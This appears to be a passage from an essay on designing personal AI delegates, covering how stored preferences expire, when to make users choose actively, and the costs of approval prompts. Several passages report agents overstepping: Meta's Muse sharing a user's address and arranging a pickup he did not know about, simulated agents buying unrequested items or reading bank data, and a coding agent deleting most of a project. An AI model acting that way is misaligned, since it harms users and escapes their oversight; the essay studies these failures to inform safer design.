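### What crude forgetting loses

The simplest protection against stale guesses is to throw away old data, but recommender researchers found that this works badly. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009), Yehuda Koren analyzed Netflix ratings and found that people's tastes in films changed over time. Even so, using only recent ratings, or steadily discounting older ones, lost too much useful information. Koren got better predictions from a model that kept all the ratings and separated lasting tastes from passing effects, such as a day when someone rated everything harshly.

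This is also an objection to gradual decay if a delegate uses it to predict what someone will like. The objection is weaker if the delegate uses decay to decide when to check with them. The delegate can still draw on ten years of orders when choosing what to propose, but require more recent evidence before buying without asking.

Language models have a related problem, which Li and colleagues measured with simulated users. They generated six months of conversations with an assistant for each of 360 users, averaging about 4,300 turns per user. Life events changed some preferences, and the user mentioned the event but not the new preference. For example, one user liked Socratic discussion until she became a chief executive and began to want direct frameworks. The test then offered five possible replies to a later question. If the user had expressed a preference that later changed, one of the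 wrong replies matched the old preference.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8 percent of the time. Ten models did worse than chance, partly because the researchers kept only questions that all five of their screening models got wrong without the history. On average, 29.2 percent of wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly, and all 25 models were above 25 percent. Accuracy was also 2.7 percentage points lower on average for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. The bias toward the old preference is consistent but fairly small, and most of the low scores have other causes.

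When the researchers discarded all but the ten most recent turns, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 to 42.8 percent. That is an extreme cut from thousands of turns, but keeping the ten that looked most relevant to the question worked about as badly. Both methods usually removed the conversation about the life event, which doesn't look relevant to a question about conversational style.

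Stating the change plainly helped much more. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 27 and 58 percent when they saw only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence where the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. In a separate check, at least two of three people picked the intended new preference in 87 percent of cases after reading about the event, so the clues were usually enough for people. A delegate that asks Ines after she changes jobs, and records her answer in words, may therefore do better than one that tries to work out the consequences alone.

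Jiang and colleagues tested expiry more directly by checking whether a model still relied on a user's short-term interest after it had ended. They built simulated digital lives for 200 users from anonymised social media activity. Failures included answers that focused on a car the user had finished shipping or a cruise they were no longer planning.

| Memory used with GPT-5.5 | Score | Answers relying on the expired interest |
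|---|---|---|
| A written profile that the model keeps revising | 80% | 26% |
| Lookup of short dated facts (Mem0) | 57% | 51% |

GPT-5.5 scored 73 percent when it could see the whole history. Mem0, a commercial memory system, did worst even though its facts carried dates, so storing dates achieves little unless the system has a rule for using them. The revised profile did best, whereas *OP-Bench* found that summaries tended to do worse than plain lookup, but the two tests measure different things. A model that rewrites its notes has regular chances to remove a trip that has ended, but whatever stays in the notes may then show up in answers to unrelated questions.

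A case from Chen and colleagues shows how lookup can retrieve a user's outdated preference and miss one that still applies. Their benchmark gives agents delivery, restaurant and travel tasks for 56 invented users, whose preferences the researchers added, changed and removed between tasks. One user had switched from spicy food to light Cantonese dishes but still had a long-standing rule that delivery shops must be rated at least 4.3. When she asked for a Cantonese dessert, the lookup system retrieved an old order for spicy Sichuan food but not the rule about ratings. The agent found the right dessert but ordered it from a shop rated 4.0. An agent with a regularly revised summary kept the rule and chose a shop rated 5.0.

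Across all the tasks, including those where nothing had changed, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 50 percent with the full history, 45 percent with a revised summary and 43 percent with lookup. Most model families stayed below 50 percent even when the researchers gave them the user's correct current preferences, so better expiry rules would fix only part of the problem.

HabitusMem's overall scores have a similar limitation. On 5,000 questions about users with long histories, it scored 54 percent with one agent and 48 percent with another. Both scores were about five points above the best rival memory system but below an agent that read the full history. Yet when Lu and colleagues removed the examples that trained it to update entries, accuracy rose by less than a point with one agent and fell by about a point with the other. A benchmark average can evidently fail to show whether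 a system handles changed preferences well.

### Arrangements that end by themselves

Expiry may also affect whether people trust a delegate with a task at all. The best evidence comes from *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026), which reports an experiment with about 1.4 million readers of a large European newspaper. In the spring and summer of 2018, readers who reached the paywall saw an offer for a two- or four-week trial, either free or for €0.99. Some trials became paid subscriptions, which eventually cost €34.99 a month, unless the reader cancelled. Others ended unless the reader renewed.

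With auto-renewal, 35 percent fewer readers took out any subscription during the trial period, and 7 percent fewer did in the 20 months after it. Over both periods together, 23 percent fewer subscribed. Fewer than one reader in 200 subscribed at all, so these are large relative changes in a small number.

Of those who accepted auto-renewal and stayed after the trial, more than half didn't visit the site during the next two weeks. The researchers estimate that nearly half of readers are prone to staying subscribed when they want to leave. In any given month, they estimate, such a reader who wanted to leave had an 85 percent chance of failing to cancel, which is close to what the card-replacement study found. They also estimate that about nine in ten of these readers know this about themselves, which gives them good reason to avoid an offer that relies on their remembering to cancel.

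Revenue per reader stayed slightly higher when the newspaper offered auto-renewal, although the difference was no longer statistically significant by month 16. A company that looked only at revenue might therefore see little reason to let arrangements end.

The study suggests that people will more readily let a delegate start something if they know it will stop automatically. Ines might let the delegate buy groceries unsupervised until Christmas but refuse to let it do so indefinitely. The effect could be weaker when stopping is easy, since the newspaper made people cancel by phone, letter, email or a contact form. The result also applies more to permissions than to guesses, because Ines gets no chance to turn down an inferred preference before it enters her profile.

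Arrangements that end automatically can also leave people without something they still want. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, readers whose trials ended automatically rarely renewed. Most probably didn't want the newspaper at full price, and those who did would soon hit the paywall again and see an offer. A household gets no such reminder when a delegate silently stops doing something useful.

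Android handles this well for app permissions. Since Android 11 came out in 2020, the system has withdrawn access to location, the camera and similar features from apps that nobody has opened for a few months. If someone opens the app again, it can ask for access again, so a lapse takes a few seconds to fix. The method works less well for apps that run mostly in the background, which users can exempt. A delegate is that kind of app, because a household may rely on it for months without opening it.

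Payment systems for agents also use expiry dates. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs an "intent mandate" for purchases that an agent will make while the user is away. The mandate states what the agent may buy and when its authority ends. This limits how long a mistaken instruction can cost money, but it doesn't test the preference behind the instruction. A delegate could request a new mandate for Thai food every month based on the same four receipts, so the preference stored in the user's profile needs its own expiry date.

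## Requiring the person to choose when a decision is consequential

A delegate can have an accurate, up-to-date profile and still make decisions that the person should make. Suppose Ines's delegate correctly predicts which charity she would support in memory of her late father. If it donates without asking, the right charity gets the money, but Ines hasn't made the gesture herself. Other decisions need her attention because a mistake would be expensive or would hurt someone else. For all these decisions, a designer can require active choice, with nothing preselected. Choosing this way usually takes more thought than glancing at an unfamiliar restaurant or confirming a brand of coffee, so the delegate needs some way to tell which decisions justify it.

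### Five tests of consequence

The easiest thing to check is how much money or harm is at stake, but many harms don't show up in the price. A €6 bottle of cough syrup could be dangerous for a child who takes another medicine.

The delegate should also consider how hard the decision would be to undo. A €900 flight that Ines can cancel free of charge puts less at risk than a €90 flight that she can't. But she has to notice the booking in time to cancel it, so a 24-hour cancellation period is of little use if she looks at her delegate's bookings once a week.

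A third test is how uncertain the delegate is about what the person wants. It may have too little evidence, or the person may not have formed a preference yet. Ines has never chosen a secondary school, and her records can't reveal a view she hasn't formed. A language model may still guess confidently, so the delegate should also check whether she has ever made a similar decision.

A profile describes what one person wants, but the delegate's decisions also affect other people. Ines's husband and daughter have to live with many of the results, and so does a friend waiting for a reply to an invitation.

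Finally, some decisions express who a person is. Gifts, donations, condolence letters and political or religious commitments matter partly because of who chose them. A rough test is whether Ines would mind if people found out that her delegate had made the decision. She wouldn't care if the heating company knew that software had paid its bill, but she might be mortified if a friend learned that software had picked her wedding present. People differ on this, and many executives have been content to leave gifts to a secretary, so Ines should be able to tell the delegate which kinds of decisions she wants to make herself.

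The tests often disagree, as these invented cases show.

| Decision | Money or harm at stake | Hard to undo | Preference unclear | Affects others | Expresses who she is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual heating bill, €400 | High | No | No | Little | No |
| Donation to a political campaign, €10 | Low | Often | Perhaps | Little | Yes |
| Non-refundable flight on fixed dates, €90 | Medium | Yes | No | Little | No |
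| Reply to a friend's wedding invitation | Low | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| One Thai dinner, €35 | Low | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A delegate that asked Ines only about payments over €50 would interrupt her about a bill she always pays, but would not ask her before making a donation that reveals her politics.

A more careful calculation doesn't fix this. The first three tests combine into an expected loss, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by what Ines couldn't get back. If one heating bill in 1,000 is wrong and correcting it takes €20 worth of effort, the expected loss is 2 cents. It is €2 for the donation, given a 20 percent chance that she wouldn't have wanted it, and €4.50 for the flight, given a 5 percent chance of a mistake. The donation now ranks above the bill but still below the flight, because the calculation counts only the €10, not what the donation means to Ines. The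 delegate should therefore treat each of the last two tests as a reason to ask, even when the expected loss is small.

A single Thai dinner is minor, as the table shows, but fifty a year cost €1,750 and mean that a man who likes cooking doesn't cook on Thursdays. Because no single order will seem important enough to ask about, the delegate should apply the tests to the pattern as well as to each order.

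Long tasks have a similar problem, because a minor job can contain a serious step. In September 2026, a user named Matt Robb let Muse handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes screenshots he posted. According to them, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and he didn't realise that anyone was coming. Meta began investigating, and it was unclear at the time whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or had acted on authority he had already given it. The second possibility is arguably more instructive, because someone can agree to sell a thing online without considering that a stranger will then need their address. Once shared, the address can't be taken back, and it is their family's address too. A delegate would have to apply the tests to each step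 to catch this.

### Four forms of choice

Once a delegate has decided to ask, it can require more or less of the person. Suppose Ines's delegate has found her daughter an after-school swimming class that costs €240 for the term.

| What Ines does | What the delegate writes | What it has already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Approves one selected action | "Book swimming on Tuesdays for €240?" | The activity, the day and the price |
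| Picks from a set with nothing preselected | "Swimming, drama, chess, or nothing this term?" | Which activities to consider |
| States a view before seeing the delegate's pick | "What would you like her to do this term? Then I'll show you what I'd suggest." | Its own suggestion, which Ines hasn't seen |
| Writes the criteria | "What should I look for, and what matters most?" | Only that she needs an activity |

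The approval prompt is the weakest form. It isn't an active choice, because the delegate has already made the selection. Ines compares swimming with having nothing arranged, when it would be more useful to compare it with drama or chess. Approving takes one tap, while declining means she has to arrange something else, perhaps before a registration deadline. She is therefore likely to approve anything tolerable.

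Suppose there are ten activities, and Ines would accept six of them. If the delegate suggested one at random, she would approve it 60 percent of the time, but it would be her favourite only 10 percent of the time. If it showed her three at random, her favourite would be among them 30 percent of the time, and she could pick it. A decent profile would improve these figures, but the approval rate would still overstate how well the delegate knew her. Techlicious reports that, according to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, users of its coding tool approved 93 percent of permission prompts. That figure calls for the same caution, because it could reflect good proposals, inattention or both.

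A prompt can also draw attention to the wrong detail. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) gives the example of an order for shoes in the wrong size but with a plausible total. Someone who checks only the price will approve it.

Picking from a set lets Ines compare options, but the delegate still controls what is in the set. The set should include something outside the profile and should always let her reject everything. Even then, it helps little if she knows only one of the options, as the Bing experiment showed for search engines.

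If Ines states her view first, the delegate's suggestion can't influence it. She may say that her daughter seems lonely and should do whatever her friends are doing, which no list of activities would have brought out.

Writing the criteria gives Ines the most control, because she decides how to weigh cost against travel time or her daughter's wishes. It also takes the most effort, although one set of criteria can serve for several terms. The main weakness is that people often discover what they care about only when they see real options. A class might be cheap, nearby and on the right day, but her daughter would hate it. The delegate should therefore come back with a few classes that fit the criteria and let Ines revise the criteria after seeing them.

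### What Muse and Dots ask now

Meta says Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. When Muse reached the UK in November, GeekRadar reported that each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Permission to read email is also separate from permission to send it.

A component called Sentinel enforces these rules. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Meta executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving reflexively, so Muse goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

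Muse can't override Sentinel. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Tarek Sheasha (2026), a vice-president at Meta, explains that the designers separated the two because they assumed attackers might manipulate the agent through the data it reads. Sheasha acknowledges that Muse will still make mistakes, and says the aim is to make them rarer and less damaging. An approval prompt suits that aim well, because a user who sees a payment to an unknown shop can stop it, whatever the agent has been reading. The prompt is much less suited to finding out whether the user would have preferred a different purchase, and Meta's description of Sentinel doesn't suggest that it is meant to do that.

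OpenAI's rules for Dots are similar. Users define what a Dot can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) adds that a Dot's unsolicited research uses read-only tools, so it can't send messages or change anything in a connected app. Any follow-up action goes through separate checks. Purchases need approval, and users have to change passwords themselves.

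In November, OpenAI added a wallet for Dots, at first for American subscribers to its Pro plans. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. Listing the items should help users catch mistakes like the wrong shoe size. The fingerprint confirms who approved the order, but that person may not have read it.

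OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives the most explicit tests, though it covers connected apps in general and doesn't mention Dots. An action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Examples include sending an invitation, deleting a file and making a purchase. Users can have ChatGPT always ask, or they can let it read, take low-risk actions or, in some cases, take any supported action without asking.

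Users can also change these settings from within a prompt. Besides allowing or refusing the action, the prompt may offer to allow future low-risk actions through the same account, or to always allow supported actions. If Ines taps "always allow" just to finish a calendar entry, she also approves hundreds of later actions while thinking about only one. OpenAI limits the damage by not offering "always allow" for actions that need additional safety review.

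Other companies require approval for slightly different actions. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* requires it for anything that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an external system. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that need approval even on websites where the user has chosen "always allow", including downloading a file and entering potentially sensitive information.

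These rules work well for decisions that involve money or are hard to undo. They partly cover decisions that affect other people, through messages and shared information. None of them singles out a decision because the agent is unsure what the user wants, or because the decision expresses who the user is, so a donation in memory of Ines's father would probably get the same prompt as a purchase of socks.

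The rules also apply only when the agent takes an action, such as sending, buying or deleting something. A delegate can leave a cousin off a draft guest list without doing any of these. If Ines later approves the finished invitations, she has technically consented to the omission, but the prompt gave her no reason to think about it.

Approvals for individual purchases may not last either. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to their agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Such limits resemble written criteria, but they only restrict how much the agent may spend and on what kind of thing. Ines could set a monthly limit of €200 for gifts without ever telling the delegate what makes a good gift.

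### When an employer required a decision

The best-known evidence for active choice comes from a large American financial services firm that used it by accident. Until November 1997, the firm gave new full-time employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan. It then replaced the form with a phone number that employees could call to enrol. The firm made the change for convenience and didn't expect it to affect saving.

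*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) compared people hired in the first seven months of 1997, who had to decide whether to enrol in a savings plan, with people hired in the same months of 1998, who could enrol by phone if they wished. Requiring a decision raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points. Within three months of being hired, the 1997 group had reached a pattern of saving that took 30 months to develop under the phone system.

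The researchers couldn't separate the effect of requiring a decision from the effect of using a paper form, because the new system didn't use paper. Several other changes made at the same time, including loans from the plan and more investment funds, probably made the plan more attractive in 1998, so the true effect may be larger than 28 points. Employees who declined in 1997 also had to wait until the following January for another chance, which might have pushed some to join, though the researchers conclude that this didn't drive the result.

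Automatic enrolment, in which employees join unless they opt out, can raise participation by even more, over 50 percentage points in some companies. But about three quarters of employees who join this way keep both the default contribution rate and investments at first. That is fine if everyone should save roughly the same amount, but if a young single parent and an older employee without savings need very different rates, the default will be wrong for at least one of them.

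Carroll and colleagues conclude that active choice works best when people's needs vary widely and they tend to procrastinate. A default works better when most people need the same thing, or when they know too little about the subject to choose well.

Suppose that filling in the form takes $20 worth of effort, and that each month of delay loses an employee $15. Acting now costs $20 and acting next month costs $35, so someone who weighs present and future costs equally acts now. Someone who counts future costs at half their size sees next month's cost as $17.50 and procrastinates. A month later they face the same comparison and wait again. A deadline removes the option to wait, which would otherwise keep looking cheaper. The researchers' model also allows effort to vary from day to day, so waiting for a quiet afternoon can be sensible.

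The first condition applies differently to delegates, because a pension default is the same for everyone, while a delegate's guess is a default tailored to one person. Carroll and colleagues considered tailored defaults and noted that they help less when people differ in ways an employer can't observe. For delegates, the condition therefore depends on how much people still differ after the delegate has taken their profiles into account. That remaining difference is probably very small for coffee and large for where Ines's daughter should go to school.

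The argument about procrastination applies fairly directly to delegates. If Ines has meant to review her savings for two years, a delegate that makes her pick a monthly amount would probably help her. But only about 5 percent of the new employees failed to return the form, and the researchers attribute this to the form coming in a packet with legally required documents and to reminders from the personnel department. People can ignore a delegate's notification much more easily. The employees also faced this decision once, in their first month at a new job. A delegate that demanded several such decisions a week would get less careful answers.

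People often use a delegate because they know little about the subject. Ines may not understand the exclusions in four home insurance policies, and making her pick one would only transfer the work to someone less able to do it. She does know whether the family could cover a €2,000 repair from savings. The delegate can ask her about that and compare the policies itself. This lets her make an active choice about her aims while delegating the technical part, an option the pension form didn't offer.

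Some people will want even less involvement than that. Carroll and colleagues point out that some would welcome a trustworthy third party to decide for them, which is roughly what a delegate is meant to do. Requiring them to choose anyway raises a question of paternalism as well as design.

### When required choice did not help

Organ donation seems like another good candidate for a required choice, because people's wishes vary and they put off thinking about death. In 2011, California began requiring people who applied for a driving licence to answer the donor question, which they had previously been able to skip. Judd Kessler and Alvin Roth (2014), in *Don't Take 'No' for an Answer*, found that registrations fell after the change. They also ran an experiment in which participants made real changes to their donor registration, and requiring an answer did not increase registrations either.

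The likely explanation is that procrastination wasn't the main obstacle. The new employees had to find time to call a phone line, but licence applicants already had the donor question in front of them. The new rule only stopped them from leaving it blank, and some who were unsure presumably said no.

A forced "no" can do more harm than a blank. Kessler and Roth found that people were less willing to donate the organs of someone who had answered no than of someone who had never registered. The refusal looked like a considered wish, although the person might have answered only because the form required it.

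A delegate could easily make the same mistake. If it asks Ines whether she wants to give to her old university and she declines because she is about to board a train, it may record a stated preference and never ask again. A required choice should therefore include an option such as "I haven't decided", which the delegate should store as missing information, not as a refusal.

### Deciding before seeing advice

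Most research on asking people to decide before seeing AI advice comes from work on overreliance, the tendency to follow that advice even when it is wrong. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) showed 199 participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. In one version, people decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third, they had to click to see it.

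Taken together, these three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing people the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the technique may be least helpful to those most inclined to accept whatever a delegate proposes.

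In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested whether 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays should see the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first apparently made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad.

An X-ray has a correct reading, whereas Ines is the main authority on which charity she wants to support, so relying less on the delegate's suggestion is more clearly an advantage for her than for someone reading an X-ray. But she could still hold on to a first answer she gave without knowing the alternatives. After she answers, the delegate should show her its suggestion with a reason, and make changing her answer as easy as keeping it.

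The most recent experiment directly compares several kinds of friction in chatbots. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 participants to complete short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six deliberately awkward ones.

| Version | What it required |
|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | A prompt of at least 20 words, for a reply at most about half as long |
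| User Echo | The user's own tentative answer before the model replied |
| Hold Reveal | Holding down four keys at once to see the reply |
| Timer Lockout | Moving a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds |
| Less is More | Reading one sentence at a time |
| Elenchus | Responding to questions, because the model gave no answers |

All six versions increased workload, the time people took and their sense of owning the result. Only some changed how well people recalled or recognised the material. Chen and Gero conclude that friction helped when the extra effort went into forming or interpreting the answer, and hindered people when it went into managing the interface. The same version could help one person and hinder another, depending on how they worked.

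People's sense of ownership rose even when the friction was only holding down four keys, which gave them no more say over the content. Holding the keys made it hard to copy the text, so they may have written more themselves. Still, a designer shouldn't take a stronger sense of ownership as proof that people made the decision. If a delegate made Ines hold a button for five seconds before each Thai order, she might well feel more responsible for the dinner without having had any more part in choosing it.

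User Echo is the closest of the six to asking Ines for her view first, and the extra time and effort it requires would probably carry over to a delegate. The benefits are harder to predict from 24 people doing short writing tasks. Chen and Gero also cite work by Zhi and colleagues, who found that starting a task alone could improve critical thinking if people had enough time. Even a good question about a school would therefore be a mistake if the delegate asked it as Ines was leaving for work.

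### Fitting the form to the decision

These results suggest treating the decisions in the first table differently from one another. The heating bill needs no prompt while the amount is close to normal. If it jumps by a third, the delegate can hold the payment and ask. An approval prompt is enough for the flight, because Ines knows what she wants and only has to catch errors. The prompt should show the dates, airports and cancellation terms as prominently as the price.

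When Ines's preference is unclear, the delegate should offer a set of options with nothing preselected, or ask for her criteria if she doesn't know the field. For the donation, it should first ask what she has in mind, and suggest causes only if she wants ideas. Sometimes it should draft nothing. A condolence letter that the delegate drafts and Ines edits may be less hers than three clumsy sentences she writes herself, so the delegate could just remind her to write and supply the address.

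Asking Ines more carefully won't help when the delegate is missing someone else's view. If it asks only her about Thursday dinners, it won't learn that her husband would rather cook. It could ask them both the same neutral question, if he has agreed to hear from it, or at least suggest that she ask him.

A deadline makes this harder, because requiring a choice leaves no fallback if the person never makes one. If registration for the after-school classes closes on Friday and Ines hasn't answered, her daughter will have nowhere to go. The delegate could reserve a place that she can cancel for free, tell her plainly that it hasn't decided anything, and ask again before the first payment is due. If no place can be cancelled for free, the delegate needs to have found out earlier what she would want it to do if she didn't answer.

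## What interruptions cost and how people respond to too many

Each kind of question described so far is reasonable by itself, but Ines gets all of them. In one week her delegate might ask about the swimming class, check whether she still likes the coffee, suggest a Korean restaurant and request approval for six purchases. Every question takes a few seconds and may break her concentration or irritate her. If one comes at a bad moment, she may drop the task. If there are too many, she may switch them off, or keep answering without reading them and give a question about her daughter's school no more attention than one about crackers.

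Some of these effects are much easier to see than others. A provider's records can show how long Ines took to answer and whether she turned the prompts off, but not whether she gave a quick "yes" because she was sure or because she was tired.

### Seconds and concentration

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, timed 113 American adults who didn't work in software as they supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the agent's assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

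One group approved or refused every action. For another, an AI model reviewed the actions, let eight through and referred ten to the person. The last group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | AI review first | User's own rules |
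|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Time per prompt | 8 seconds | 12 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The number of prompts fell much more than the time people spent. AI review removed 44 percent of the prompts but only 16 percent of the time, probably because the remaining prompts were the harder ones. User-written rules reduced prompts by 39 percent and time by 9 percent, though the time saving was too small to distinguish from chance. That group's time included about 31 seconds spent setting the rules, which people wouldn't have to repeat every day, so the saving might grow with longer use. Still, a company that advertises "40 percent fewer interruptions" may be saving its customers very little time.

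Approving every action at this rate would take about 14 hours a year, worth some €430 at €30 an hour. But a single eight-second approval takes only 7 cents' worth of time. Counting only that time, prompting would be worthwhile if it prevented one unwanted €35 dinner in every 500 orders. The case against frequent prompts therefore depends mostly on drawbacks other than the time they take.

Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan measured some of the effects of interruptions in a 2006 experiment on computer tasks. When an interruption came in the middle of a task instead of between tasks, people took 3 to 27 percent longer to finish the main task, made twice as many errors and reported 31 to 106 percent more annoyance. The interruptions were the same, so the differences came from the timing. Timing is a particular problem for delegates because people use them so they can do something else, and almost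 any question will interrupt it.

### Approving everything in advance

Some people stop the interruptions by telling an agent not to ask. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead to this. In 80 of the reports, the user had approved every action in advance, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompts gave users too little information to judge an action, because they showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. One or both of these problems contributed to 105 of the reports.

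These figures don't measure the risk of approving everything, because people report harm more often than uneventful use, and nobody knows how many users chose the same setting and came to no harm. In many of the reports, the agent had also made a mistake or another safeguard had failed. But where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the harmful cases involved losses that the user could not fully recover.

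One of the users had switched off deletion protection so that an agent could remove some duplicate files. This was sensible for that one job, but the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. If the protection had come back on automatically once the duplicates were gone, the later deletion would at least have required a new decision.

Others leave the prompts on but stop reading them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about coding agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, the true rates of inattention are probably higher.

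The interviews help explain this. One participant stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another often approved things without much thought because of a deadline. A third complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

In the survey, 77 percent of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said the same of requests they hadn't expected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it only works if important requests look important. Many of a delegate's most consequential choices look minor, as with the cousin missing from the guest list.

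Salerno and colleagues conclude that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing deadlines, and warn against systems that treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. Ines's delegate made that mistake when it counted the Thai dinners she approved as evidence of her taste. If she approved them out of fatigue, those approvals would be even weaker evidence.

### Cookie banners

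Cookie banners are an example of too many requests on a much larger scale. EU law requires websites to get consent before placing most tracking cookies on a visitor's device. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission acknowledges "consent fatigue and the proliferation of cookie banners" in the proposal.

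The Commission wanted to let people set their choice once, in the browser. It estimated that this would save businesses €820 million and the public sector €320 million, as well as about €4.98 billion a year in productivity. Euronews (2026) considers the last figure slightly inflated, because the Commission got it by multiplying the number of website visits by the seconds people spend clicking. Even if the figure is accurate, it comes to about €11 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. At €30 an hour, that is an irritating but modest 22 minutes a year.

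More seriously, the answers are a poor guide to what people want. In 2019, Christine Utz and colleagues published experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. People responded more often to a banner at the bottom left of the screen. They were more willing to accept tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Designs that nudged people towards accepting had a large effect. Even millions of valid clicks could therefore mainly reflect the banner's design.

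The proposal also limits how soon a site may ask again after someone refuses. The Commission suggested a six-month wait. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, agreed on four months in October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet taken a position.

A longer wait between requests makes false consent less likely. Suppose that someone who doesn't want tracking has a 10 percent chance of accepting each request because they are tired or in a hurry. If the site asks every month and stops once they accept, the chance that they accept within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 percent. The chance falls to 27 percent if the site asks every four months, and to 19 percent if it asks every six. A delegate that keeps proposing something until Ines agrees, and then treats the matter as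 settled, would produce the same kind of false consent. It should let her refusals last at least as long as her acceptances.

The Council removed the browser setting from its text in June, and 19 groups have since asked the EU to restore it (Rijo, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, 2026). A single website can do little about the total number of banners a person sees, but a delegate can remember one answer and apply it in every shop it uses.

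### Apple's screen-recording prompts

In test versions of macOS Sequoia in the summer of 2024, Apple began asking people every week whether apps they had allowed to record the screen could continue to do so. This was reasonable because such an app can capture passwords and private messages, and someone may have forgotten installing it. But many people use these apps every day for screenshots or video calls, and they and the developers complained. Within weeks, Apple changed the interval to a month. In macOS 15.1, released that October, it also showed fewer prompts for apps that people had already approved and used regularly.

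The final version puts more of the questions where they are likely to be useful. People probably want an app they open every morning, and are more likely to be surprised by one they have forgotten. However, the final version gives less protection against a familiar app that records more than its user realises. There are no public figures on how many people withdrew access after a prompt, so it is hard to say whether monthly reminders stop much unwanted access.

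The rule about regular use has to be adapted for a delegate. When Ines opens a screenshot app, she shows that she wants it, but a delegate can keep ordering groceries whether or not she still wants them. As with expiring preferences, only her own actions should count as use, such as adding items to the grocery list.

### Who finds friction hardest

An interruption that helps one person can defeat another. *Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026) studied six designers developing product ideas with an AI tool that deliberately made its suggestions awkward to use. The tool hid every second word, displayed the text slowly or replaced ideas with cryptic metaphors. Some participants made good use of this. One thought up her own ideas during the delay and found the metaphors liberating. Another participant, who already scanned AI text for keywords, hardly noticed the missing words.

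Two of the six designers found the friction only obstructive. One of them, who normally copied the AI's text, said she just wanted the ideas so she could move on. The other coped at first but gave up on the metaphors, saying, "This hurts my brain". The metaphors always came last, so he may have been tired by then. Kocaballi and colleagues suggest that the people who most need friction may be the least willing to accept it. A sample of six is too small to establish that, but it is consistent with the cognitive-forcing experiments, in which people who enjoyed effortful thinking benefited more.

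People also differ in how many questions they want. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 first-time users try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Some wanted to see only the final result, while others wanted regular progress reports. When Operator asked one participant to take over and sign in to another service, the participant compared it to having the job thrown back. Another lost trust because the agent planned a trip without asking how many beds she needed or what view she wanted. Both agents are early products, but newer models won't make people's preferences more alike.

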